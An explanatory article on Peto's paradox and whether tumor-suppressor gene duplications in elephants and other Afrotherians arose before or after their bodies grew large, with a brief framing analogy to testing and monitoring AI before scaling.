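# Did cancer defences evolve before or after large bodies? Tumor-suppressor genes, body size and the lesson for scaling AI

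## Why large bodies need better cancer defences, and what "before" and "after" would look like

Cancer is a disease in which cells multiply without restraint. A tumor can start from a single cell, so an animal with more cells should, other things being equal, have a higher risk. An African elephant weighs more than a thousand times as much as a rock hyrax, one of its closest living relatives, and has far more cells, because mammal cells are about the same size across species. Yet elephants and hyraxes get cancer about equally often. Biologists infer that the elephant's ancestors acquired better defences as they evolved larger bodies, and the elephant genome has extra copies of several genes that block tumors.

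That inference leaves the order open. The extra genes may have come first and made large bodies possible, or genes and bodies may have changed together. Bodies may also have grown first, with more cancer until better defences evolved. A similar question arises for artificial intelligence, where developers can build ways to test and monitor a system before or after scaling it up.

### How a cell becomes cancerous

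A cell copies its DNA every time it divides, and some copying errors escape repair. Damage between divisions adds more mutations. Most mutations are harmless, but a few, known as driver mutations, remove one of the controls on growth. A tumor arises once a single line of cells has collected enough of them. In the 1950s, the statistician Peter Armitage and the epidemiologist Richard Doll estimated from the rise in cancer rates with age that this takes six or seven mutations, as *Estimating the Frequency of Single Point Driver Mutations across Common Solid Tumours* recounts. DNA sequencing has since lowered the estimate. Martincorena and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Patterns of Selection in Cancer and Somatic Tissues*, measured the excess of protein-changing mutations over silent ones in tumor genomes and estimated an average of about four driver mutations per tumor. The number varies widely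 between cancers, from two in retinoblastoma, a childhood eye cancer, to perhaps ten or more in others, according to Nunney (2020), in *Resolving Peto's paradox*.

Many of the controls that driver mutations remove depend on tumor suppressors, genes whose normal products stop damaged cells from multiplying, repair their DNA or make them die. The best known is TP53, which codes for p53, a protein that helps control cell division. According to the American Cancer Society's *Oncogenes, Tumor Suppressor Genes, and DNA Repair Genes*, people who inherit a faulty TP53 can develop Li-Fraumeni syndrome, which raises their risk of several kinds of cancer because every cell in their bodies carries the fault. In cancer patients without the syndrome, TP53 often mutates later in life, in the cells that go on to form the tumor.

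Genomes gain extra copies of genes by accident. Sometimes the cell's copying machinery repeats a stretch of DNA, including the regions that switch its genes on and off. Sometimes a cell copies a gene's RNA message back into DNA and inserts it elsewhere in the genome. This kind of copy, called a retrogene, usually lacks the original's control regions. Offspring inherit the extra copy if the accident happens in the cells that give rise to eggs or sperm, and it may spread through the population over many generations.

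An extra copy of a tumor-suppressor gene could protect an animal by raising the amount of protective protein, or by serving as a spare when a mutation disables the original. Vazquez and Lynch (2021), in *Pervasive duplication of tumor suppressors in Afrotherians*, assume that duplicates work in one of these ways, but warn that some of the copies they counted probably do nothing. Elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, according to a count cited in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025), but these may not all be working defences. For the same reason, the date of a duplication is only the earliest date at which the copy could have offered protection.

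### Peto's paradox

Within a species, cancer risk rises with body size, as expected. *Cancer risk across mammals* (Vincze, Colchero and colleagues, 2022) notes that larger dogs and larger people are more likely to develop cancer than smaller ones. Between species, the link almost disappears. The British epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed this out in the 1970s by comparing people with mice. People have about 1,000 times as many cells and live about 30 times as long, but they do not get many orders of magnitude more cancer. Biologists call this mismatch Peto's paradox.

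Larger species get somewhat more cancer, as Butler and colleagues found, but the rate doesn't rise as steeply as expected from their cell numbers. Some later authors took Peto's paradox to mean that size and cancer are unrelated across species. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, and Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, both object that Peto's claim was weaker than that.

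How steep it should be follows from the multistage model, the standard account of how mutations add up to a tumor. In Nunney's notation the risk is approximately

p ≈ C × (u × k × t)^M

where p is the chance of cancer by age t, C is the number of cells at risk, k is how often they divide, u is the chance of a driver mutation at each division, and M is the number of driver mutations a tumor needs. By age t a line of cells has divided k × t times, so the chance that it carries one particular driver mutation is about u × k × t. It needs M of them, which means multiplying M such small chances together, and any one of C cells will do. The approximation holds while the risk is small. Risk therefore rises in proportion to the number of cells, but with the Mth power of lifespan.

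For comparisons between species Peto used a shorter version, the intrinsic cancer risk K, which is the risk a species would face from its size and lifespan alone:

K ≈ D × t^6

D is maximum body mass and t is maximum lifespan. The sixth power comes from Armitage and Doll, who found in 1954 that human cancer rates rise with the sixth power of age (Balmain, 2022, *Peto's paradox revisited*). Doubling an animal's mass doubles K, while doubling its lifespan multiplies K by 64.

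Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, applies the formula to elephants and hyraxes. An elephant weighs 4,800 kg and a hyrax 3.6 kg, so mass alone makes the elephant's intrinsic risk about 1,333 times as high. The elephant's maximum lifespan is roughly 3.2 times as long, which raises the risk by 3.2 to the sixth power, or about another 1,000 times. The product is about 1.4 million. The commentary gives this figure as 13.37 million, about ten times the result of its own inputs. Cancer prevalence is around 4.5% in both animals, so if the formula is right, elephants suppress cancer about 1.4 million times as effectively as hyraxes do.

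The exact figure deserves little weight because it depends heavily on the exponent. With a fourth power instead of the sixth, to match an average of four driver mutations, the lifespan factor drops to about 100 and the total to somewhat over 130,000. K is also a relative measure, not a probability, since no animal can have a cancer risk above 100%. Nunney began with a model mouse that weighs 20 grams, lives two years and has a 1% lifetime risk of a given cancer. He scaled it up to a human of 60 kg and 80 years, and to a blue whale of 150,000 kg and 90 years, without changing its defences. The lifetime risk came out at 100% in both, for cancers of the bowel, the liver and the oesophagus.

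Slower cell division does not explain how large animals avoid high rates of cancer. Their cells use energy more slowly and may also divide and mutate more slowly, but when Nunney let the division rate fall with size as metabolic rate does, the predicted cancer risk for the human and the whale still reached 100%. The explanation also fails within species. If it were right, large dogs would get less cancer than small ones whenever a tumor needs four or more driver mutations, but they get more. Large species must therefore have evolved better protection at some point.

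### Reading the past from a family tree

To find out whether cancer defences evolved before or after large bodies, biologists need to map the history of both onto the same family tree of species. Each fork represents a common ancestor, and each branch represents the time between one fork and the next. Researchers date the forks using differences in DNA, which accumulate over time, and tie some forks to fossils of known age. The branch leading to a group's last common ancestor is called the group's stem lineage.

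Much of the evidence on whether cancer defences or large bodies came first comes from Afrotheria, the mammal group that includes elephants, sea cows, hyraxes, aardvarks, tenrecs, golden moles and elephant shrews. Within this group, elephants are most closely related to sea cows. Hyraxes split from their shared line earlier, and the other members, most of them small, split off earlier still.

Ancestral reconstruction estimates what the animals at the forks of an evolutionary tree were like. For body mass, the simplest version treats evolution as a random walk. Butler and colleagues explain that, in this model, the change along a branch comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance equal to the rate of evolution multiplied by the elapsed time. An ancestor's estimated mass is then a kind of weighted average of its descendants' masses, in which near descendants count for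 more than distant ones.

Such averages tend to overestimate the size of a shared ancestor if several lineages grew large independently and only living species are included. Vazquez and Lynch therefore used an Afrotherian tree with 39 extinct species alongside 77 living ones, and a model that allows sudden jumps in size. The fossils matter a great deal for hyraxes, which today weigh a few kilograms but once included animals of several hundred kilograms. The estimates are still imprecise, with 95% intervals of about 3 to 118 kg for the ancestral hyrax and about 62 to 956 kg for the ancestral sea cow.

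Gene duplications can be traced in a similar way. If elephants and manatees both have an extra copy of a gene and hyraxes do not, the duplication most likely happened in an ancestor that elephants and manatees share but hyraxes do not. Vazquez and Lynch accepted only reconstructions to which their model gave a probability of at least 80%. They also warn of "ghost" duplications. If a gene duplicated in that shared ancestor but manatees later lost the extra copy, the method will assign the duplication to the elephant line alone, which is too late. Such errors make defences look younger than they are, which biases the evidence against the view that defences came first.

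Vazquez and Lynch also calculate K for the ancestors, but K cannot show whether cancer defences or large bodies came first. Nobody knows how long the ancestors lived, so they estimated lifespan from reconstructed body mass, and an ancestor's K therefore mostly reflects its estimated size. Their "reduction" in cancer risk along a branch is the extra protection that a lineage would have needed to keep its cancer rate steady. It does not show when the lineage evolved that protection.

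### Three possible orders

With a dated tree in hand, the three orders lead to different expectations about genomes and about disease.

| Order | Branches that carry the duplications | Small relatives | Lineages that have just grown larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences first | Older than the branches where bodies grew | Share the extra copies, if they split off after the duplications | No extra cancer |
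| Together | The same branches as the growth | Lack the extra copies | Little or no extra cancer |
| Size first | Younger than the branches where bodies grew | Lack the extra copies | More cancer, until defences catch up |

Wensink (2016) argues in *Size, longevity and cancer* that Peto's paradox is circular. On this view, large, long-lived animals are large and long-lived because their cells resist cancer, so their low cancer rates are unsurprising. This fits the idea that defences came first, because it implies that a lineage without strong defences would never have become large.

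Vazquez and Lynch started from the idea that body size and cancer defences evolved together. They expected the Afrotherian branches where bodies grew to have more duplicated tumor suppressors than the other branches.

*A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* (da Silva, 2026) uses that name for the idea that large size comes before the defences to match it. Dog breeders established most European breeds within the last 200 years, which may be too little time for large breeds to evolve matching defences. The hypothesis predicts that these large modern breeds should get more cancer than ancient breeds of the same weight, whose lineages have had at least 500 years. Compton and colleagues raise the same possibility for species in general, suggesting that defences may lag behind for a while when a lineage's size changes fast.

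These tests are all less clear-cut than the table suggests. A small animal with extra tumor suppressors supports defences first only if its ancestors were small too, because it may instead have kept defences that larger ancestors needed. Birds are a possible example. Erten, Tollis and Kokko (2025), in *Shrinking to bird size with dinosaur-level cancer defences*, model a lineage that shrank from about 220 kg to 0.8 kg over some 77 million years, and ask whether its defences would have decayed as fast as its body size or more slowly. Counting how many small species share a duplication does not help either because, as Lynch points out, four relatives that inherited a trait from one ancestor count as a single observation.

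Cancer rates can distinguish between the three orders only in lineages that changed size recently. If large bodies evolved before better defences, we would expect excess cancer only during the lag between the two. Elephants have been large for millions of years, long enough for any early excess to have disappeared, so a low cancer rate in elephants today is compatible with all three orders.

Counting genes can also underestimate a species' cancer defences, because duplication is only one kind of defence. Changes in how strongly a gene is switched on, or in how well the immune system recognises tumor cells, don't alter the number of copies. A large species with no extra tumor suppressors may still have evolved protection, either before or after it became large.

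### Two events on one branch

The greatest difficulty is that growth and duplication often fall on the same branch, and reconstruction describes only the branch's two ends. For example, a branch 20 million years long might start with a small animal carrying one copy of a gene and end with a large animal carrying two. The second copy may have appeared in the first million years and the growth in the last, or the reverse, or the two changes may have progressed together. The ends look the same in every case. A researcher who sees both changes on one branch will be tempted to record them as simultaneous, so a coarse tree tends to favour "together" even when one change came first.

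More species would help, since each one that split off partway along the branch divides it into shorter pieces. Extinct animals can do this for body size, because we can estimate mass from bones, but seldom for genes. The extinct relatives of elephants whose genomes Vazquez and Lynch used, such as the woolly mammoth and the American mastodon, were already large, so we cannot tell from them how many copies their small ancestors had.

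There may also be no single answer for a whole lineage. Afrotherians evolved larger bodies in steps, on several branches, and genes duplicated on several branches too. A duplication can come after one increase in size and before the next.

To order two events inside a branch, researchers need a separate date for each. Fossils can show roughly when bodies grew. Researchers can estimate when the gene was copied by comparing the original with its copy. The two sequences start out alike and then collect mutations separately, so the number of differences gives an approximate age. Both dates have margins of error, and where those overlap, the order remains unknown.

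## Theory: when natural selection can favour an extra defence

Where the dates are too imprecise to settle the order, biologists can still work out which orders natural selection could have produced. The usual starting point is evolutionary biologist Leonard Nunney's 1999 paper, *Lineage selection and the evolution of multistage carcinogenesis*. Its argument implies that larger bodies evolve first and extra defences follow, probably soon after.

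### Selection through early deaths

Natural selection within a body favours tumors, because cells that divide faster than their neighbours leave more descendants. A growing tumor soon contains enough variation to evolve ways around the body's defences. The animal cannot evolve during its lifetime, so it depends on the defences it inherited.

*The real war on cancer* (Nunney 2012) explains how such defences still evolve. A tumor's cells normally die with the animal. An animal that dies young leaves few or no offspring, while animals whose genes make tumors rarer leave more. Nunney calls this lineage selection, meaning selection that favours groups of replicating units (here, bodies made of cells) that keep their members from cheating. It requires that unrelated units do not join the group and that the group lasts much longer than a generation of its members, and bodies meet both conditions.

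Cancer in old age matters much less to natural selection, because an animal that has finished breeding and raising its young has already passed on its genes. In later work Nunney therefore counts risk only over the reproductive lifespan, from birth to the end of parental care. *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53* (Nunney, 2022) puts this at about 11 years for a rock hyrax, 55 for a human and 65 for an African elephant. Kokko and Hochberg (2015) point out in *Towards cancer-aware life-history modelking* that if a cancer always kills before its victims breed, the advantage of a gene that prevents it equals the share of animals the cancer would have killed. The advantage is smaller for cancers that strike later.

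In a small animal, early deaths from cancer are rare, so an extra defence has almost no benefit. As a lineage evolves larger bodies, these deaths become more common, and any variant that prevents some of them begins to spread. Selection cannot prepare a lineage for a size it has not yet reached. The biologist Vera Gorbunova describes the same sequence in *A New Study Claims to Challenge Peto's Paradox*, where larger bodies bring a trend towards more cancer and extra tumor suppressors then compensate for it.

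Peto had instead suspected that whatever allows a species to grow large and live long might also happen to protect it from cancer, in which case size and defences would change together. Nunney objects that there is no reason to expect a by-product to match the added risk so closely. Selection could produce a close match because it becomes stronger as more animals die early of cancer and weaker as fewer do.

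Genomes may contain traces of this selection. Potievskiy, Shatalov and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Oncosuppression Under Selection Pressure*, compared 46 mammals and looked for genes that had changed faster or more slowly than the genome-wide average would predict. In heavy mammals and on the branches ancestral to them, DNA-repair genes had changed unusually fast, while genes that control the cell cycle had changed unusually slowly. Slow change suggests that selection preserved a gene. Fast change may reflect selection for better repair, but it also occurs when selection stops removing harmful mutations, and the method cannot distinguish the two. It also cannot show whether the repair genes changed before or after body size increased on the same branch.

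### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose cancer kills 0.1% of animals before they finish reproducing when adults weigh 1 kg, and this share rises in proportion to body mass. A duplicated tumor suppressor halves the risk. It also lowers reproduction by 0.2%, perhaps because it kills some healthy cells along with damaged ones.

| Adult mass | Early cancer deaths without the duplicate | Benefit of the duplicate | Cost | Net effect |
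|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.2% | −0.15% |
| 4 kg | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0 |
| 10 kg | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | +0.3% |

At 1 kg, selection works against the duplicate. At 4 kg, the duplicate's benefit equals its harm, and at 10 kg its benefit of 0.5% is more than twice its harm, so it tends to spread. If a lineage grew from 1 kg to 10 kg, its early cancer deaths would quadruple before selection could begin to favour the duplicate.

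Whether selection favours the duplicate depends heavily on its drawbacks. With none, it would be slightly beneficial at every body size, but the benefit might be too small to matter because chance also affects which genes become common, especially in small populations. Nunney gives a rough threshold of 1/(2Ne) for the benefit, below which chance outweighs selection. Ne is the effective population size, the number of breeding animals in an idealised population that would be equally exposed to chance. With an Ne of 10,000, the threshold is 0.005%, and selection could favour a duplicate with no drawbacks in animals of just over 100 grams. With an Ne of 500, the threshold is 0.1%, and the animals would have to weigh more than 2 kg. A defence with few drawbacks can therefore spread in a large population long before bodies become large.

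### How defences could come first

A duplicate whose benefit is below the threshold spreads or disappears as if it had no effect. Most disappear, but a few spread to the whole population by luck, through genetic drift. A population of N animals carries 2N copies of an ordinary gene, since each animal inherits one from each parent. If each copy has a chance U of duplicating in a generation, an average of 2N × U duplicates arise per generation, and each has a 1 in 2N chance of eventually reaching every animal. The population size cancels out, so new duplicates become established at an average rate of U per generation.

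Nunney thinks the TP53 retrogenes of elephants spread mainly by drift. For these retrogenes, U is about 1.1 in a million. With 25-year generations, a lineage with one copy would gain a second after about 23 million years on average. Later copies would come faster because every copy can duplicate.

Drift can spread a spare tumor-suppressor gene through a lineage of small animals, but it cannot keep the gene working. Selection too weak to spread a gene is also too weak to remove the mutations that break it. In *Peto's paradox and the hallmarks of cancer*, Nunney and Muir (2015) expect truly redundant gene activity to decay. For drift to supply a defence before large bodies evolved, the lineage would have to start evolving larger bodies before the spare gene broke down.

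A gene lasts longer if the animal also needs it for something else. DNA-repair genes are the clearest example. *Solutions to Peto's paradox revealed by mathematical modelling* (Caulin, Graham and colleagues, 2015) notes that they evolved billions of years before multicellular life, so they cannot have begun as protection for large bodies. Selection can later give an old gene a new use, such as by making it more active in a tissue where it previously did little. Nunney treats this as an alternative to gene duplication.

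Nunney and Muir suggest that selection recruited an existing gene, BRCA1, as an extra defence in the breast and ovary. Women who inherit a faulty copy have a high risk of cancer in those two tissues but not in others, as one would expect if the gene had been recruited to protect them. Nunney and Muir had earlier examined 15 tumor suppressors and eight proto-oncogenes, which are genes that can drive cancer when mutated. More than 60% were most active in the tissues where inherited faults in them cause cancer. A gene recruited in this way may be much older than the large body it helps protect, even though its role as an extra defence is not.

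Long life can also favour strong defences in a small animal. If a tumor needs four driver mutations, doubling lifespan raises cancer risk as much as a 16-fold increase in body size. Naked mole-rats weigh about 35 grams but can live for more than 28 years, and Nunney cites experiments in which their cells showed an additional mechanism that stops growth when they touch other cells.

The bat *Myotis lucifugus* weighs about 10 grams and lives up to 34 years. Caulin and colleagues found that its genome has 63 annotated copies of FBXO31, a gene that helps stop cell division after DNA damage. No other mammal in the database they searched had more than one. They suggest that the extra copies offset the cancer risk of a long life, but counting the copies does not show that the copies work.

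It is less clear that defences that evolved for long life would later permit a large body. If they are only just strong enough for the animal's lifespan, evolving a larger body will raise the cancer risk again. To avoid this, the lineage would need defences stronger than its lifespan required, or its lifespan would have to shorten as its body size increased. Such shortening is probably rare, since larger species usually live longer.

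### Cancer as a limit on body size

Kokko and Hochberg model selection on body size as well as selection on defences. They use the multistage model without the approximation for small risks, which in the notation used earlier is

B(t) = 1 − (1 − (1 − e^(−u × k × t))^M)^C

where B(t) is the chance that an animal has developed cancer by age t. Here 1 − e^(−u × k × t) takes the place of u × k × t, and the outer terms keep the risk from exceeding 100% in very large animals. The model adds a constant death rate from other causes, such as predators. Animals reproduce at a steady rate until they die or get cancer, so a longer cancer-free life means more offspring.

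In one of their examples, a large animal would live 10 years on average without cancer, but cancer cuts this to 7.8. Halving the animal's size would raise its average lifespan to 8.3 years, while a better defence would raise it to 9.4. The same kind of improvement may bring no benefit to a small animal with many predators, because something else nearly always kills it before cancer does. Defence most benefits animals that are both large and long-lived, which are also the animals most endangered by further growth.

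In the version with three driver mutations, growing 10% larger shortens expected lifespan by at most 3.3%. Risk rises with roughly the cube of age, so an animal with 10% more cells reaches any given level of risk only about 3% sooner. If being larger brings in 4% more offspring a year, selection will favour it despite the extra cancer. Males that fight over mates could gain far more. Selection for reproductive success can therefore increase body size at least a little before cancer defences improve.

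Body size probably cannot evolve far ahead of cancer defences. Erten and Kokko (2021), in *Cancer risk and sexual conflict as constraints to body size evolution*, calculated how strongly selection opposes a given percentage increase in size when cancer alone affects fitness. This opposition grows with body size and could eventually stop larger bodies from evolving. Kokko and Hochberg also expect size increases to stall in lineages that have no workable way to improve their defences.

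An earlier paper, *From zygote to a multicellular soma* (Erten and Kokko, 2020), simulated bodies growing from a single cell. Seven evolving traits governed how cells divided, specialised and died. Strategies that evolved in large bodies also worked in small ones, but those that evolved in small bodies failed in large ones. Under these assumptions, a lineage cannot evolve a much larger body without changing its defences.

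Birds may be an example of the easier direction. The early version of the bird study, *Bird size with dinosaur level cancer defences* (2020), notes that birds live longer than non-flying mammals of the same weight and descend from larger dinosaurs. Nunney expects a species that shrinks in the wild to lose its surplus defences eventually, either because they reduce fitness or through genetic drift.

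In the simulations, large bodies did best when their cells tolerated more damage before dying than cells in small bodies did, so large size did not favour more of every defence. An extra gene that makes cells die more readily could therefore harm a large animal, even if it prevents some tumors.

### Growth and defence in alternating steps

If body size can get only a little ahead of cancer defences, the two may have increased alternately. In the example of the invented duplicate, early cancer deaths rise to 0.4% as the lineage grows to 4 kg. Just beyond that size, the first duplicate spreads and cuts them to about 0.2%. They return to 0.4% by 8 kg, where a second duplicate with the same effects would do as much good as harm. The same is true of a third at 16 kg. Early cancer deaths keep rising and falling between 0.2% and 0.4% as the animals get steadily heavier. A biologist who compared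 the living descendants would find almost no link between size and cancer, and on a coarse family tree the growth and the duplications would appear to have happened together.

Actual defences may come in much bigger steps, and a single extra gene might make up for a thousandfold increase in size. An extra tumor suppressor gene that works independently of the others adds two driver mutations to the number a tumor needs, because the copies from both parents have to fail. Caulin and colleagues modelled bowel cancer in a whale with 1,000 times as many cells as a human and the same 90-year lifespan. Requiring two additional mutations was enough to lower the whale's risk to about the human level. In a second model, in which lines of stem cells can die out, one additional mutation was enough.

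A longer lifespan increases the number of tumor-suppressor genes a species needs. Nunney estimates that a hyrax-like ancestor evolving into an elephant would need one or two extra genes, depending on the type of cancer. His earlier calculation gives two to six extra genes for a change from the size and lifespan of a mouse to those of a human, if cell division does not slow down with size.

With defences this powerful, a lineage would have too little protection for a time, then acquire a gene that provides enough for a much larger body. It could then grow for a long period. The gene would have spread in response to earlier growth, but before most of the growth visible in the lineage's history. Whether size or defences came first therefore depends on the period of growth in question.

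Surplus protection may also arise because selection rarely acts on one problem alone. A gene that spreads because it prevents one common cancer may also reduce others that were still too rare to affect selection. Kokko and Hochberg point out that a defence favoured mainly in large males will usually appear in females too, even if they are smaller and need it less.

Kokko and Hochberg leave open whether defences evolved in small steps matched to growth or in major changes followed by gradual growth. The answer probably depends on how often useful mutations arise. If they are common, defences will evolve soon after size increases, but if they are rare, a lineage may remain near the maximum size its existing defences allow for millions of years and grow larger only after a new defence evolves. Nunney and Muir add that the kind of defence depends on the genetic variation available when selection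 acts, so two lineages that grow by the same amount may end up with different defence genes.

### The lineages that are missing

Living animals are a biased sample of the lineages that grew large, because those without adequate cancer defences may have died out. According to the review *Peto's Paradox*, a population under pressure from cancer must evolve better suppression or suffer lower fitness and possibly extinction. A more recent review, *Trans-Scale Insights into Variability in Radiation Cancer Risk*, makes a similar point about the survival of species.

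Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 lineages start evolving larger bodies. Twenty already have a spare defence, and all of them survive. Of the 80 without one, 20 evolve it in time and 60 die out. The defence came first in half of the 40 surviving lineages, even though only 20 of the original 100 had it when they started to grow. Studies of living species would therefore overstate how often defences came first and would miss most of the harm done by growing without them.

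However, extinction may not be the usual outcome. In a population where the largest animals often die of cancer before they breed, smaller ones leave more offspring and the average size stops rising. Crespi and Summers (2005) list constraints on the evolution of body form among the effects of selection against cancer. Such lineages could still be alive as small species, and their size alone would not show whether cancer, food or predators had kept them small.

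## Reconstructed gene duplications in elephants and their relatives

Selection theory allows more than one order, so biologists have turned to animal genomes. Earlier researchers had found extra copies of TP53 and a few other tumor suppressors in elephants, but they had looked specifically for those genes. Nobody knew whether an equally careful search of a small mammal would find just as many. Vazquez and Lynch therefore searched for duplicates of most human genes in both small and large Afrotherians, and estimated on which branches of the family tree the duplications happened.

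Duplicated tumor suppressors occur in both large and small lineages, which suggests that an animal does not have to be large to acquire them. It is less clear whether the duplications or large bodies came first in the elephant's own lineage. Some of the elephant's extra genes are older than the lineage's most extreme increase in size, but most arose on branches where body size was also increasing.

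### How Afrotherian bodies grew

Vazquez and Lynch used an Afrotherian tree with 39 extinct species from Puttick and Thomas (2015), *Fossils and living taxa agree on patterns of body mass evolution*. Both teams estimated ancestral body masses with a model from Elliot and Mooers (2014), *Inferring ancestral states without assuming neutrality or gradualism*. An ordinary random walk draws changes from a normal distribution, so very large changes almost never occur. Elliot and Mooers used a distribution with heavier tails, so most changes are small but an occasional one is huge.

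They illustrated the difference with a simulated tree of six species. They multiplied one species' value by ten, as if it had evolved rapidly, and estimated the ancestors' values again. The random-walk model spread the change over many branches, which made the estimates for several ancestors much larger. The new model treated the change as one rare jump, and its estimates for the ancestors barely changed.

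The estimated weight of the common ancestor of Afrotherians depends more on the choice of model than on whether fossils are included. Puttick and Thomas estimated that it weighed about 0.1 kg with the jump model and 1.45 kg with the random walk. Leaving out the fossils raised the jump-model estimate only to 0.13 kg, although the upper end of the 95% interval rose from about 1 kg to 12 kg. If the ancestor was heavier than the jump-model estimate, the first increase in size was smaller.

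Vazquez and Lynch put the common ancestor at 0.26 kg. (They give a 95% interval of 0.31 to 3.01 kg, which does not contain that estimate, so at least one of the figures is probably a mistake.) On the line to elephants, the estimated mass then rose in steps:

- 17 kg in the ancestor shared with aardvarks, hyraxes and sea cows, a group called Pseudoungulata
- 25 kg in the ancestor shared with hyraxes and sea cows, called Paenungulata
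- 297 kg in the ancestor shared with sea cows, called Tethytheria
- 413 kg in the first members of Proboscidea, the group that contains elephants and their extinct relatives
- 4,114 kg in the last common ancestor of elephants and mastodons

Tenrecs and golden moles, which together form the group Afrosoricida, stayed small.

### Finding the extra copies

Vazquez and Lynch looked for 18,011 human genes in 13 Afrotherian genomes, seven of them from elephants and their extinct relatives, and in an armadillo and a sloth for comparison. They had already excluded gene families whose members are hard to tell apart, such as the genes for smell receptors. For each human gene, a program found every similar stretch of DNA in the animal's genome. It then compared each stretch with the human genome and kept it only if the best match was the original gene.

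Broken genomes can produce false duplicates. Sequencing machines read DNA in short pieces, which software joins into longer ones. If the software fails to join three pieces of a single gene, a simple search finds three matches and counts three copies. Vazquez and Lynch corrected for this with a measure they call estimated copy number by coverage:

copy number = (total matches, added up over every letter of the gene) ÷ (number of letters with at least one match)

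Three pieces that do not overlap give a value of 1, because the program finds each letter once. Two complete copies give 2. A complete gene plus a copy of half of it gives 1.5, the lowest value that Vazquez and Lynch accepted as a duplication. They deliberately counted some partial copies because earlier work had found that incomplete copies can still function.

To place the duplications on the tree, they estimated how many copies of each gene the ancestors had. Their model treats all changes in copy number as equally likely, so a change from one copy to twelve on a single branch counts as one event.

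### Comparing the duplicates with chance

Vazquez and Lynch tested whether tumor suppressors are unusually common among the duplicated genes with pathway enrichment, using Reactome, a database that groups genes by the biological processes they take part in. Suppose 2% of all genes belong to one pathway that controls cell division. A branch with 100 duplicated genes should have about two from that pathway by chance, and if it has eight, the pathway is enriched. For each branch, Vazquez and Lynch then calculated what share of the enriched pathways was related to cancer.

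Some cancer-related pathways will appear by chance because so many processes in a cell are linked to cancer. To estimate how many, the researchers drew 5,000 random sets of between 10 and 5,000 genes and ran the same analysis. Of the 1,381 pathways that came up, 213 (about 15%) were cancer-related. The percentage varied with the size of the set, so they compared each branch with random sets of similar size.

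| Branch leading to | Growth in body mass | Duplicated genes | Cancer-related share of enriched pathways | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudoungulata (aardvarks, hyraxes, sea cows, elephants) | 67-fold | 9 | 0% | 15% |
| Paenungulata (hyraxes, sea cows, elephants) | 1.45-fold | 28 | 18% | 13% |
| Tethytheria (sea cows, elephants) | 11.8-fold | 83 | 63% | 19% |
| Proboscidea (elephants and extinct relatives) | 1.39-fold in one passage, 1.06-fold in another | 157 | 39% | 10% |
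| Afrosoricida (tenrecs, golden moles) | No major increase | 79 | 37% | 15% |
| The rock hyrax | 1.6-fold | 383 | 3% | 15% |

The percentages count pathways rather than genes, and some are based on very few pathways. On the Paenungulata branch, 18% is four of 22 pathways, when about three would be expected by chance. The excess is much larger on the Tethytheria branch, with 29 of 46 pathways compared with an expected eight or nine. Even there, the number of extra tumor suppressors may be modest, because one gene can belong to many pathways. In the African savanna elephant, for example, a few genes that control chromosome separation account for many overlapping pathways.

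The table's growth figure for Proboscidea is misleading. The study's only proboscidean genomes come from elephants, mammoths and a mastodon, so the genetic branch ends at the last common ancestor of elephants and mastodons. The body-mass tree also includes older fossil relatives, and its Proboscidea label refers to an earlier, much lighter ancestor. The 157 duplications therefore belong to a branch on which mass rose about 14-fold, from 297 kg to 4,114 kg. Without this correction, the table appears to show a burst of duplication in a lineage that was hardly growing.

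### Extra tumor suppressors in small animals

Vazquez and Lynch found that 14 of the 23 branches and species they examined had a larger share of cancer-related pathways than chance would produce. They had expected an excess of duplicated tumor suppressors only where bodies had grown, but the 14 included small animals such as the tenrec, with a share of 22%, and the common ancestor of tenrecs and golden moles, with 37%.

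This supports the view that defences can come first. If small animals often acquire extra tumor suppressors, a lineage may already have some when it starts to grow. Birds may have inherited their extra genes from large ancestors that needed them, but these small animals did not, because the common ancestor of all Afrotherians was small. Vazquez and Lynch suggest that widespread duplication may have helped hyraxes, sea cows and elephants to evolve large bodies repeatedly.

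However, small Afrotherians share this tendency with elephants but not the duplications themselves. The 79 duplications in the ancestor of tenrecs and golden moles happened after that line split from the elephant line, so they cannot have protected any elephant. Any early defence that elephants inherited must have arisen on an older branch. The best candidate is the stem lineage of Afrotheria, since tenrecs and elephants could both have inherited an extra copy of a tumor suppressor that duplicated there, but Vazquez and Lynch give no count of duplications for it.

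Elephants inherited the 28 genes that duplicated on the Paenungulata branch, when their ancestors weighed around 20 kg. These duplications came before the lineage grew to 297 kg and long before it reached four tonnes. They are the clearest case of early duplication in the elephant lineage, but the duplicated genes were involved in hardly more cancer-related pathways than a random set of genes would be.

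Duplications on the Tethytheria branch coincided with the 12-fold increase in body mass to 297 kg and preceded the further 14-fold increase that produced animals the size of modern elephants. If the reconstruction is right, the claim that tumor suppressors duplicated before elephants became gigantic is therefore well supported, but this doesn't show that they duplicated before the lineage began to grow.

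### Growth and duplication on the same branches

Tethytheria is the branch that best fits the idea that size and defences evolved together. Mass rose almost 12-fold, 83 genes duplicated, and the share of cancer-related pathways was more than three times that expected by chance. With the corrected growth figure, Proboscidea fits too. The 157 genes that duplicated there are enriched for 12 cancer-related pathways that Vazquez and Lynch found enriched on no other branch, including several that repair DNA and several that control cell division.

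The rock hyrax, by comparison, has 383 duplicated genes of its own, far more than either of those branches, but only one of its 35 enriched pathways was cancer-related. The method evidently does not find tumor suppressors wherever it finds many duplicates. Hyraxes have also had little need for new defences. They weigh about 3 kg today, while Vazquez and Lynch estimate that the common ancestor of hyraxes and elephants weighed 25 kg. The line to living hyraxes therefore probably shrank, although the paper lists a 1.6-fold increase in size.

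The Tethytheria and Proboscidea branches are too long to show which change came first. Puttick and Thomas date the common ancestor of hyraxes, sea cows and elephants to about 62 million years ago from DNA alone, and the common ancestor of elephants and mastodons to about 25 million years ago. Together, the two branches span about 37 million years. Adding fossils moves the older date back to 99 million years ago, which makes the branches even longer.

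### The largest jump

The greatest proportional increase in size came early, on the branch to Pseudoungulata, where mass rose 67-fold. Vazquez and Lynch found only nine duplicated genes on that branch and no enriched pathways related to cancer. Taken at face value, this suggests that bodies grew first and the extra tumor suppressors followed on later branches.

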